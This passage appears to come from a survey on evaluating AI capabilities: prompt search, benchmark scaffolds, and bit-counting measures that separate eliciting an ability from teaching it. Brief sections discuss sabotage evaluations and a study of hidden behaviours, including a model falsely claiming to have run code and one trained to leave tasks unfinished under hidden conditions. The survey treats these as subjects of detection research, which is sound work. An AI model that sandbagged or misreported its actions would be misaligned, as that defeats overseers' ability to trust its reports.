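Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels match only one run. A machine implements a program only if it would also have moved to the state the program requires had it been in another state or received another input. Nothing about the rock ensures this. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered by defending a weaker claim, that over a limited time every such system implements the trace of a single run.

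Capability evaluation needs more than the weaker claim. Saying that a model can add implies something about how it would handle sums that nobody has given it yet. A prompt fitted to 100 known questions is like Putnam's labels, which he chose after seeing what the rock did. Held-out items sample the situations that did not come up when the prompt was fitted.

Even correct behavior in every situation may not show how a system works. Chalmers imagines a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. He shows that if the simple machine also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, it meets a standard definition of implementing the complicated one. He proposes requiring that separate parts of the machine correspond to separate parts of the program, and checking this again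 means looking inside the machine.

Aaronson asks the more practical question of how anyone would use a waterfall to play chess. The player would need one procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state of the water and another that reads a good move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that for any such method there is an equally good one that leaves out the waterfall and needs about as much time and memory, which would mean that the two procedures were computing the move themselves.

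Complexity theorists, who study how much computing different problems need, have a formal version of this worry. They show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. But if the translator can solve the second problem itself, the translation doesn't show how hard the first one is. So they allow only translators too weak to solve the second problem alone.

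A fixed prompt can contain the results of earlier work, so it may not meet this requirement even though it only adds text before a question. The search that produced the text may have used thousands of labeled examples, and that search is as much a part of the encoding as the text is.

Most of the hard cases can be judged sensibly by leaving out the model, as Aaronson leaves out the waterfall, and seeing what can still be done. A few lines of code can look up a question's number in an answer key, and kernel regression on the stored samples does practically as well as the random transformer, so in both cases the model contributes little. A botany guide can't answer questions unless something reads and applies it, so the model contributes reading but not botany. A password is a meaningless string without its model, so the capability it unlocks belongs to the model.

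This check requires judgment about what counts as a fair replacement for the model. A pocket calculator can replace a model on addition, but that isn't evidence that the model can't add, because the calculator does the arithmetic itself. A fair replacement uses only what the input contains and a mechanism that is simple compared with the task.

### The model's ability and the user's

Much of the disagreement so far comes from treating two questions as one. The first, attribution, is whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model together with its input. The second, obtainability, is whether someone could easily get this performance by using the model. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction in passing when they write that even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware by using it.

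Whether a capability belongs to the model or to the model plus its input is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same in every evaluation of a model as part of the model. If a company always runs its model with the same botany guide in the prompt, it makes sense to say that the model and guide together can identify plant diseases. If users write their own prompts, it makes more sense to say that the model can apply a guide. Similarly, a model that can write harmful text keeps that ability behind a perfect filter, even though the product as a whole lacks it.

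Obtainability depends less on convention, but an evaluator has to specify the user. It would usually be enough to state their budget, their level of skill, whether they have access to the weights, and which documents they start with. The cost restriction failed as a definition of a model's capability because it gave different results for different people. That variation is useful for judging obtainability, because different people pose different risks.

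An assessment of misuse may need to answer only the second question. The weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy, for instance, is about how much a system helps people with basic technical training. Suppose a model knows little about some dangerous procedure but can turn a few published papers into instructions that a novice could follow. The harm to victims is the same whether the knowledge was in the weights or in the papers, so what matters is how much harder the work would have been without the model.

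That comparison also rules out the troublesome cases. To write an answer key for a dangerous task, a person must already have the answers, so the model adds nothing. Someone with enough samples of a function can use kernel regression, so they don't need a random transformer. The textbook case still counts, as it should, because the guide is easy to get and the model saves the user the effort of learning to apply it. The effort required can also change quickly. If one person spends a month finding a prompt and posts it online, everyone else can copy it.

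Attribution still matters when nobody will supply the input. A buyer wants to know how a model will do on next year's plants with the buyer's own prompts. An evaluator assessing whether a model might sabotage its developer's work needs to know what the model can do with the inputs it will ordinarily receive, including any documents it can find. The evaluator also needs to know the model's propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. If the model could carry out the sabotage only after someone searched for a special string and put it in the prompt, the evaluator should worry mainly about who might do that.

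## Automatic prompt search on trained language models

A trained language model can usually attempt a task when given an instruction, and prompt search is used to improve on that attempt. Some search methods require access to the model's weights, but anyone who can use the model can run the methods that need only its outputs.

### Searches that use the weights

AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, builds a hard prompt by swapping tokens. Li and Liang describe it as a search for trigger words that, placed beside every input, bring out a model's factual knowledge or its judgment of whether a text is favorable. The program starts with arbitrary tokens and runs the model on a batch of labeled questions. It then calculates the gradient g at one position of the prompt, which shows how a small change in each number of that token's embedding would affect the loss. This gives an estimate of what would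 happen if another token took its place:

change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, g is (0.5, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). A token with the embedding (0, 1) would change the loss by about −1.5, and one with the embedding (1, −1) would change it by about +1, so the first looks better. The program can compute these estimates quickly enough to rank the whole vocabulary, but they are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The program therefore runs the model with each of the most promising candidates, keeps the best, and moves to another position. With ten positions and 100 candidates for each, a round takes 1,000 trials, compared with 500,000 if the program tried all 50,000 tokens of a vocabulary at every position.

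Gradient descent can adjust a soft prompt's numbers directly, without swapping tokens. With Li and Liang's default settings, training goes through the data ten times in batches of five. For 22,000 examples, it makes 44,000 adjustments and scores examples 220,000 times. Their soft prompts worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning for turning data tables into sentences. They did better than fine-tuning on topics missing from the training data, a result that stored answers could not explain. On news summaries they did slightly worse, scoring 35.05 against fine-tuning's 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

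### Searches in which a language model writes the prompt

Most recent methods work without access to a model's weights, which developers of commercial models usually keep private. OPRO gives a language model earlier prompts with their scores and has it write a better one, for up to 200 rounds. One prompt it produced for school math problems was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

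Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, introduced PE2, which also uses the model's mistakes. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the prompts found so far on validation questions and keep the best four.
2. For each of these, draw four small batches of questions that the model got wrong.
3. Show GPT-4 the prompt, the wrong outputs and the correct answers, and have it work through a list of questions, such as whether the prompt describes the task correctly.
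4. Have GPT-4 write a new prompt for each batch, which makes 16.

PE2 produces 48 new prompts over three rounds, then tests the one with the best validation score. Starting from "Let's think step by step", it raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 86.0% to 92.3% on one set of school math problems and from 60.9% to 64.0% on another.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the writing model a fuller record of each attempt, including the reasoning, tool use and any error messages. It tries a new prompt on a small batch first and runs the full validation set only if the score improves. It also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation question, unless another prompt makes it redundant. If prompt A is best on two questions and prompt B on a third, GEPA keeps both and picks A twice as often as the starting point for the next rewrite. Keeping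 several prompts stops the search from using its whole budget to refine one early success.

On six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The searches on Qwen3 8B took between 1,839 and 7,051 scored runs, most of which were used to choose among prompts. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, used 24,000 runs and reached only 48.9, although it did better than GEPA on competition math. However, the starting prompts were very bare. GPT-4.1 Mini's largest gain, from 38 to 69, was on questions that require information from several documents. One of the starting prompts for that task only named the inputs and asked for a search query, while the optimized one explained that the query should find what the first search had missed.

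### Choosing and ordering examples

A search over few-shot prompts that use five examples from a pool of 100 has about nine billion candidates, because there are about 75 million ways to choose the examples and 120 ways to order each set. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) notes that earlier research found both the choice and the order can change a model's accuracy substantially.

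There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so search programs test a sample. BootstrapFewShot runs the model on training questions, keeps the attempts that gave the correct answer, and puts them in the prompt as examples. A variant draws many sets of these examples at random and keeps the set that scores best on validation questions. Testing 20 sets on 100 validation questions requires scoring 2,000 answers. Both methods need only the model's outputs and the correct answers.

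Krazius and colleagues compared putting examples in the prompt with searching for better instructions, using GPT-4o-mini and 200 test questions from each of six datasets. A simple instruction averaged 74.5%. An instruction search modeled on PE2 did no better, averaging between 74.0% and 74.3%. A fixed set of 200 examples reached 77.8%. Choosing the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 reached 78.3%, but this method breaks the rule that every question gets the same prompt, and a near-duplicate in the pool could reveal the answer. The best setup on a dataset was not significantly better than the runner-up in any of the statistical tests.

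### When optimized prompts fail to beat simple ones

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests six search methods on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. Every search began with one sentence asking for the best move. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved over three runs, with the best result from any method that changed the prompt. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts and adds a rule or an example to the prompt.

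| Model | Starting prompt | Best changed prompt | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | SIMBA |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | GEPA |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | GEPA |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | GEPA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | GEPA |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | SIMBA |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | GEPA |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | SIMBA |

Four models improved significantly with at least one method: Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite. In all, 14 of 43 comparisons were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. But DeepSeek's gain was only ten puzzles, and no method helped GPT-5.6 Luna, whose score fell to 23.2% when BootstrapFewShot added examples. The baseline was a deliberately minimal prompt, so the results don't show that a search would beat a careful prompt written by a chess player.

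Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from four kinds of search on qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before it answers. Three of their tasks had only 20 test questions each, too few to detect a small improvement. On 190 graduate-level science questions, though, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting any rewrite. In three runs on financial analysis, one of their own search methods lowered the score from 0.67 with the original prompt to about 0.13.

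Yang and Li conclude that prompt search can fix misunderstandings about instructions and format but can't supply missing knowledge. That is too strong as a general rule, since Yu and colleagues' competition-math hints did help. Yang and Li's searches had no comparable source of facts about the test questions. They also found a firmer limit, which is that no prompt from any of the searches helped when they cut the model's output off at 150 tokens.

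They also found that the same prompt scored 0.87 on the science questions and 0.65 two days later, a drop they attribute to a change on the provider's side. An evaluator who compares a new prompt with an old baseline could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the prompt, so both should be run on the same day.

Older methods also produce mixed results. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reports that OPRO's prompts greatly improved a larger model's performance on two sets of questions about financial documents but worsened it on medical questions.

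### Five things a prompt can add

An optimized prompt can add an answer format, a better procedure, facts, statistical patterns in the answers, or the answers themselves.

Format alone can make a large difference to scores. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition math. The prompt they found mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. Removing the trivia would restore the 66 points without adding any mathematics, so that gain would be elicitation. But a search can also fit a prompt to a particular scorer. In Yang and Li's experiment, GEPA raised GPT-6's score on financial analysis from 0.70 to 0.84, partly by copying the scoring rules into the prompt. When they deleted that passage, the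 score dropped by 0.035. This part of the gain is an artifact, unless users want the same format.

Giving the model a better procedure is usually elicitation as well. On a film recommendation task, PE2 replaced "Let's think step by step" with advice to compare genre, director, actors and other features, and validation accuracy rose from 58% to 82%. The model already had to know the films to follow this advice. A procedure detailed enough to do the hard part of the task would be teaching. Reading the prompt doesn't always show whether it elicits or teaches, because its apparent advice may not be what helps. In a case study in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), a search added incorrect instructions to a prompt and its score went up.

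Telling a model what the task is differs from giving it facts that help solve the task, which is teaching. If a test asks for sums in base 8, the base is part of the question, and a model that isn't told it is taking a different test. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for an unusual AMD chip, and let the search look up passages in technical manuals whenever the code failed. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31%, and a single prompt from the search reached 27%. Some of this gain may come from a better procedure, but the manuals clearly supplied information that GPT-4o had not been using.

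PE2 also found a statistical pattern in the base-8 task. Given only sums and answers, it proposed adding the numbers as usual, then adding 2 if both are below 50 and 22 otherwise. This happens to work for 5 + 6, which is 13 in base 8, and for 75 + 7, which is 104. It fails for 12 + 13, giving 27 instead of 25. Even so, the rule got 37% of the test sums right, while a prompt that correctly described base 8 got 17%, or 28% after optimization. The test sums were held out, but they resembled the training sums too closely to expose the shortcut, so the rule's higher score does not reflect better base-8 addition.

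Finally, the search may put answers in the prompt. In the chess study, the feedback after a wrong move could include the correct one, so the writing model could have copied solved positions into its prompt. The separate test puzzles guard against this. Agrawal and colleagues had no separate test tasks in their code-writing experiments, because they wanted to solve the same tasks they searched on. That is sensible for getting faster code, but it gives no evidence about how the prompt would work on other tasks.

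Real prompts combine several of these. The prompts that improved Flash Lite's chess were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice. A single worked example can show a format, a procedure and a fact at once.

### When a stronger model writes the prompt

In many of these studies, a strong model writes prompts for a weak one, so part of the weak model's score may come from the strong model's knowledge. GPT-4 wrote PE2's prompts for text-davinci-003. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the prompts. It solves 55% of the puzzles on its own, while the models it wrote for solved between 6% and 32% before the search.

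On the chess puzzles, BootstrapFewShot and its random-search variant raised Flash Lite from 26.3% to 32.4% and 33.2% using only puzzles it had already solved, with no stronger model writing the prompts. SIMBA, which did use a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised it to 33.9%. GEPA, whose prompts contain long written instructions, raised it to only 27.0%. Flash Lite's improvement therefore seems to owe little to the stronger model's chess knowledge and is probably mostly elicitation. For DeepSeek, however, examples alone hardly helped and GEPA gave the only significant gain, so some of the stronger model's knowledge may have contributed to its score.

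Sometimes we can tell from a prompt's text whether it supplied knowledge the model lacked. PE2's best prompt for the first set of math problems includes the reminder to "add or subtract as needed", which could have taught the model almost no mathematics.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by having the model write its own prompts. Qwen3 8B did this with GEPA and still gained almost ten points on average, although the labels and feedback could have supplied information too. GPT-4o-mini also wrote its own prompts in the study by Krazius and colleagues, without success. An evaluator judging misuse may still want to include a strong prompt writer, because a malicious user could get help from one.

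### Do optimized prompts transfer?

Ye and colleagues tried prompts optimized for one model on four others and found no consistent pattern. The optimized prompts generally beat "Let's think step by step" on two small open models, but on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that sentence beat all of them. They suspect that the sentence is common in training data, which would give it an advantage over any paraphrase. They also kept most prompts to 50 tokens, and longer ones might transfer better.

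GEPA's prompts did transfer to another model. Those written by and for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 Mini on all six tasks. The average gain was nine points, compared with 12 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In chess, Lesort and colleagues took prompts found for one model and tested them on others, in 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt found for Jev, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others and raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 17.6%, higher than any search on DeepSeek itself had achieved. The prompt found for Flash Lite, which had brought the largest gain of all, lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models.

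Transfer to a different task can also fail. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves from standard openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The models' average move quality did not improve significantly. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on one benchmark often fail on another, and attributes this to systematic mismatches between kinds of edit and kinds of task.

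Testing a prompt on a second model mainly indicates whether its text is generally useful or peculiar to the first model. A prompt that fails on the second model may still have revealed a real ability in the first, because the second model may lack the ability, already do what the prompt advises, or need different wording. For example, a password that unlocks one model's knowledge of botany will do nothing for any other model. Success on the second model doesn't prove that the prompt elicited an ability, since an answer key or a page of facts would help any model that can read it.

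### Scaffolds tuned to one benchmark

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. It determines what the model sees and remembers, which tools it can use, and what happens after a mistake. A scaffold can add the same five things as a prompt, and people often tune it by hand. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) argues that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the system for every new task, the engineer's understanding improves and the system only receives what the engineer has learned.

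The effect can be large. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in the CORE-Bench benchmark with a scaffold made for that benchmark, and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

The best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games in which the player must work out the rules and goals. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In tests with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used a handmade scaffold and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold evidently contained a strategy for the first game that didn't help in the second.

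A general scaffold can also make a big difference, but for a different reason. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products, and neither contains any information about the games. This is elicitation, since the model could already work out the rules but the official scaffold kept removing its earlier reasoning and messages.

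ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, now reports scores under two labeled conditions. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on unpublished games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

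ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that lets it run code. The model wrote its own maze solver and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize counts the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. One could reasonably credit the model for the programs it wrote, but not for the ability to run them.

Scaffolds from outside researchers can score just as high, but their results are harder to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The procedure is general and contains no list of solutions. But the 99% is for the 25 public games, which anyone can study while designing a scaffold. Zeng and colleagues also used a second model to rerun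 every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, so the 99% is not the score of any single model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tries to separate the benefit of changing the scaffold from the benefit of extra attempts by including a version whose scaffold stays fixed. It finds a clear benefit from the changes, also on the public games.

ARC Prize handles these entries separately. Its testing policy reserves the Verified Leaderboard mainly for public models from trusted providers. Commercial providers must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers discourage a company from tailoring a model to one benchmark. Other scaffolds go on the ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard, which accepts general-purpose, reproducible entries. Most scores there come from public tasks, and ARC Prize has not checked them.

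An exceptional open-source entry can move to the Verified Leaderboard after ARC Prize runs it on unpublished tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the public and unpublished scores must be within 15 points of each other. This limit would exclude a scaffold like the one that dropped from 97.1% to 0%, but it is generous. The unpublished games are easier, so a general scaffold should score higher on them, yet an entry that scores ten points lower would still pass.

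ARC Prize also runs a competition that rewards open-source agents built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The winner of its first milestone prize used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final winner scored 72.56%. The organizers of this competition want benchmark-specific scaffolds, and the score measures the whole entry, including the work of the people who built it.

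## Telling elicitation from teaching by counting bits

Two models can have the same scores before and after fine-tuning for different reasons. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions about whether a described plant has a fungal disease, and both begin by guessing. An engineer fine-tunes them on 100 questions with correct answers, and both then get nearly all new questions right. One, the reminded model, already had the necessary knowledge of fungi and only had to learn what the task was. The other, the taught model, learned about fungi from the 100 examples. Testing on held-out questions doesn't reveal this difference, because both models pass.

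Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model takes from its training examples. They think this matters for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, while adding one it lacks takes more information.

### Loss as the length of a message

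Their measure starts from the same loss as a prompt search, −log p for a correct answer with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, this is also the number of bits that an efficient code needs to send that answer to someone who has the same model. An answer with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with probability 93% costs about 0.1 bit. (Fractions of a bit make sense because a code can pack many answers into one message.)

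Suppose Alice has the 100 questions with their answers, or labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the untuned model and have agreed on every detail of the training. Alice encodes the first label using the model's prediction and sends it. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it, Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, and so on. At the end Bob has all the labels and the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

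The length of everything Alice sent is the minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_n

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i just before the model trains on it. Some of these bits improved the model, while others paid for uncertainty that remained even after training. Donoway and colleagues subtract the second part, using the final model's average loss on held-out questions, L_test. What remains is the excess description length, or EDL:

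EDL = MDL − n × L_test

An evaluator can calculate both terms from an ordinary training run. MDL is the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data. Later passes add nothing to it, because Bob already has the labels, but they can still lower L_test.

### An example with 100 labels

The reminded model starts at a loss of 1 bit per label because it assigns yes and no equal probability. After five labels it has identified the task, and its loss drops to 0.1 bits. The taught model also starts at 1 bit and ends at 0.1, but its loss falls steadily over all 100 labels, averaging 0.55 bits per label. The table also includes a model trained on coin flips instead of correct answers, and one that could already do the task without fine-tuning.

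| Model | MDL | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminded | 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Taught | 100 × 0.55 = 55 | 10 | 45 |
| Trained on random labels | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Already able | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

The reminded and taught models finish equally good, but the taught model absorbed ten times as much information.

Labels set by coin flips give an EDL near zero because earlier labels don't help predict later ones. Alice uses a full bit to encode each label, and encoding a new label with the final model would still take a full bit. The model may memorize all 100 labels on later passes, but that doesn't lower its loss on new questions. If memorizing makes it overconfident, its test loss might rise to 1.5 bits, and the EDL would be −50. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average as long as training never makes the model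 worse on new data, so a clearly negative value is a sign of overfitting.

Five labels help the reminded model so much because they only have to select something it already has. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. One example can show which kind of answer the user wants, and a model that can add will then give that kind of answer for any other numbers.

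A single yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain plant. If the correct label is "yes", it supplies 3 bits and eliminates the other seven rules. But the model gives "yes" only a one-in-eight chance, so a label for that plant supplies only about half a bit on average.

### What happens with more data

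The EDL from a single run can be misleading, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how it changes with the size of the training set. These are the results if the engineer stops after 5, 20 or 100 labels:

| Labels | Reminded: EDL | Reminded: EDL per label | Taught: EDL | Taught: EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 45 | 0.45 |

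After five labels, the taught model has the lower total EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. A low total is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the final model performs well. EDL per label is more informative because, with more labels, it falls for the reminded model and rises for the taught one.

Under teaching, EDL per example rises at first and then falls as the training set grows. Donoway and colleagues consider a task made of separate concepts, such as ten diseases, where the model must see one example of each to recognize it. If knowing a disease saves 1 bit per question, the EDL per example is about 0.18 bits after 5 examples, peaks at 0.30 after 18, and falls to 0.10 after 100, when nearly all examples repeat something the model knows. An evaluator who tries only large training sets would see a falling curve and could mistake teaching for elicitation. This model of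 learning is deliberately simple, so the exact position of the peak means little for a real network.

Learning the answer format can cause the same mistake. Suppose every training answer reads "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", and the untuned model needs 8 bits to encode the words "The answer is". If it learns the phrase after three examples, that alone adds 24 bits to the EDL, even if the model never learns to tell yes from no. That is 2.4 bits per example over ten examples and 0.24 over 100, so the curve falls as it would in elicitation. When training teaches a new ability, the per-example EDL can drop at first because of the format and rise only later as the ability develops. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

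### What the experiments found

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) measured elicitation by limiting how many of a pretrained model's parameters training could change. They measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's score this limited training closed. If those scores are 40% and 80%, for example, a score of 60% closes half the gap. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, and model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

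At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 100 ordinary tokens. That is very little space for knowledge of a new subject, so most of what closed the gap was probably already in the weights. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format, since a model that has only been pretrained often doesn't answer in the form a test requires.

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to count the information needed to elicit or teach an ability. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from one example were in many cases enough to unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

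In the most convincing test, researchers control what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured a task that depends on it. Teaching the skill first lowered the task's information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and reversed the direction in which EDL changed with more data. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the same patterns are less certain to hold in much larger models.

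Donoway and colleagues also found that small adapters can store less information from training in elicitation than in teaching. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train instead of the whole model, most often with a method called LoRA. In elicitation, adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter, while in teaching this happened only above 1 bit. For an adapter with a million parameters, the limit would be about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in teaching. They don't have a theory that explains these values.

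### The training procedure affects the count

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the task. If the engineer sets the learning rate so low that the reminded model's loss stays at 1 bit for 50 labels before dropping to 0.1, its EDL is 45 bits, the same as the taught model's. If the program instead trains on all 100 labels as a single batch, it has to encode every label with the untuned model, which takes 100 bits. If later passes then bring the test loss down to 0.1, the EDL is 90 bits.

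Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some procedures extract information from data more efficiently than others. They recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. This works well for comparisons, but an evaluator often has just one model and wants to know whether it has an ability. In that case a low EDL is much stronger evidence than a high one. A model that performs well after absorbing 5 bits from the labels can't have learned much from them, whereas one that absorbs 5,000 may have lacked the ability or may have been trained inefficiently.

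A related method shows how narrow the useful range of settings can be. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a model's propensities instead of its abilities. An earlier prompt search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, but had found no prompts that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behavior while letting only a random part of an adapter change. With 5% of the adapter, the model reached 64% of its whole-adapter score for false claims and 0% for the other two behaviors. With the whole adapter it learned all three, and with too small a part it learned none, so neither setting distinguished the false claims from the other two behaviors.

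The method can also miss hidden behaviors. Kane and colleagues trained one model to leave tasks unfinished under certain conditions. With 5% of its parameters trainable, it learned to do this openly more quickly than a matched model without the hidden habit, but it still struggled. An evaluator without a matched model might have overlooked the habit. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior.

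Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs a different approach because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from labels. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives rewards at random, so they contain no information about which answers are correct. If the model's score still rises, the rewards can't have taught it the answers, so the improvement is good evidence of a dormant ability. If the score doesn't rise, a different training signal might still bring out the ability.

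### From weights to prompts

An evaluator can use the same formula for a soft prompt. The prompt's numbers take the place of the weights, and the search updates them after each label while the model stays frozen. For a prompt with 20 few-shot examples, the evaluator adds up the loss on each answer given only the examples before it, then subtracts 20 times the held-out loss with all 20 examples in the prompt.

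Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, provide support for this calculation. They prove that, on average, a learning curve read from the prompt in this way matches the one measured on held-out questions, and the two agreed within the expected error when they tested GPT-2. They also measure prompts and fine-tuning in the same unit, the number of bits saved on a held-out question, and show that for both

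average saving = information stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is a model's gain from learning which answers are common or permitted, without learning anything about the individual questions. The decoding loss comes from the model using the stored information imperfectly.

Suppose 90% of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test about plants are "yes", and the model starts by assigning each answer a 50% probability. Telling it this proportion reduces its average loss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits per question, a saving of 0.53 bits, without teaching it anything about plants. Chlon and Huang use this term to explain why examples with random labels can still improve a model's answers, because the examples show the model the format and the possible labels.

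EDL doesn't separate prior repair from other learning. On the lopsided test, a model that learned only the proportion of yes answers would have a positive EDL. Shuffling the labels preserves that proportion, so the EDL of a run on shuffled labels would indicate how many bits went into learning it.

A more serious problem is that counting bits misses knowledge that doesn't come from labels. The one-page guide to plant diseases involves no labels, so there are no bits to count, although it may have taught the model everything it needed. The count also misses what a stronger model knows when it writes the prompt, as GPT-4 did in PE2. In the story of Alice and Bob, GPT-4 is part of the training procedure they agreed on in advance, so Bob gets its knowledge of the subject without adding to the count. A low EDL from such a search would look like elicitation even if the stronger model had supplied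 most of the facts.

Counting the length of the finished prompt avoids this problem, because a long guide counts as long no matter who wrote it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. They then define how much a model contains about the task as the difference

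complexity without the model − complexity with the model

A program with access to the model may consist of a prompt, changed weights or compressed training data, so we can compare all three in bits. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that works in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on math problems, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of about 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

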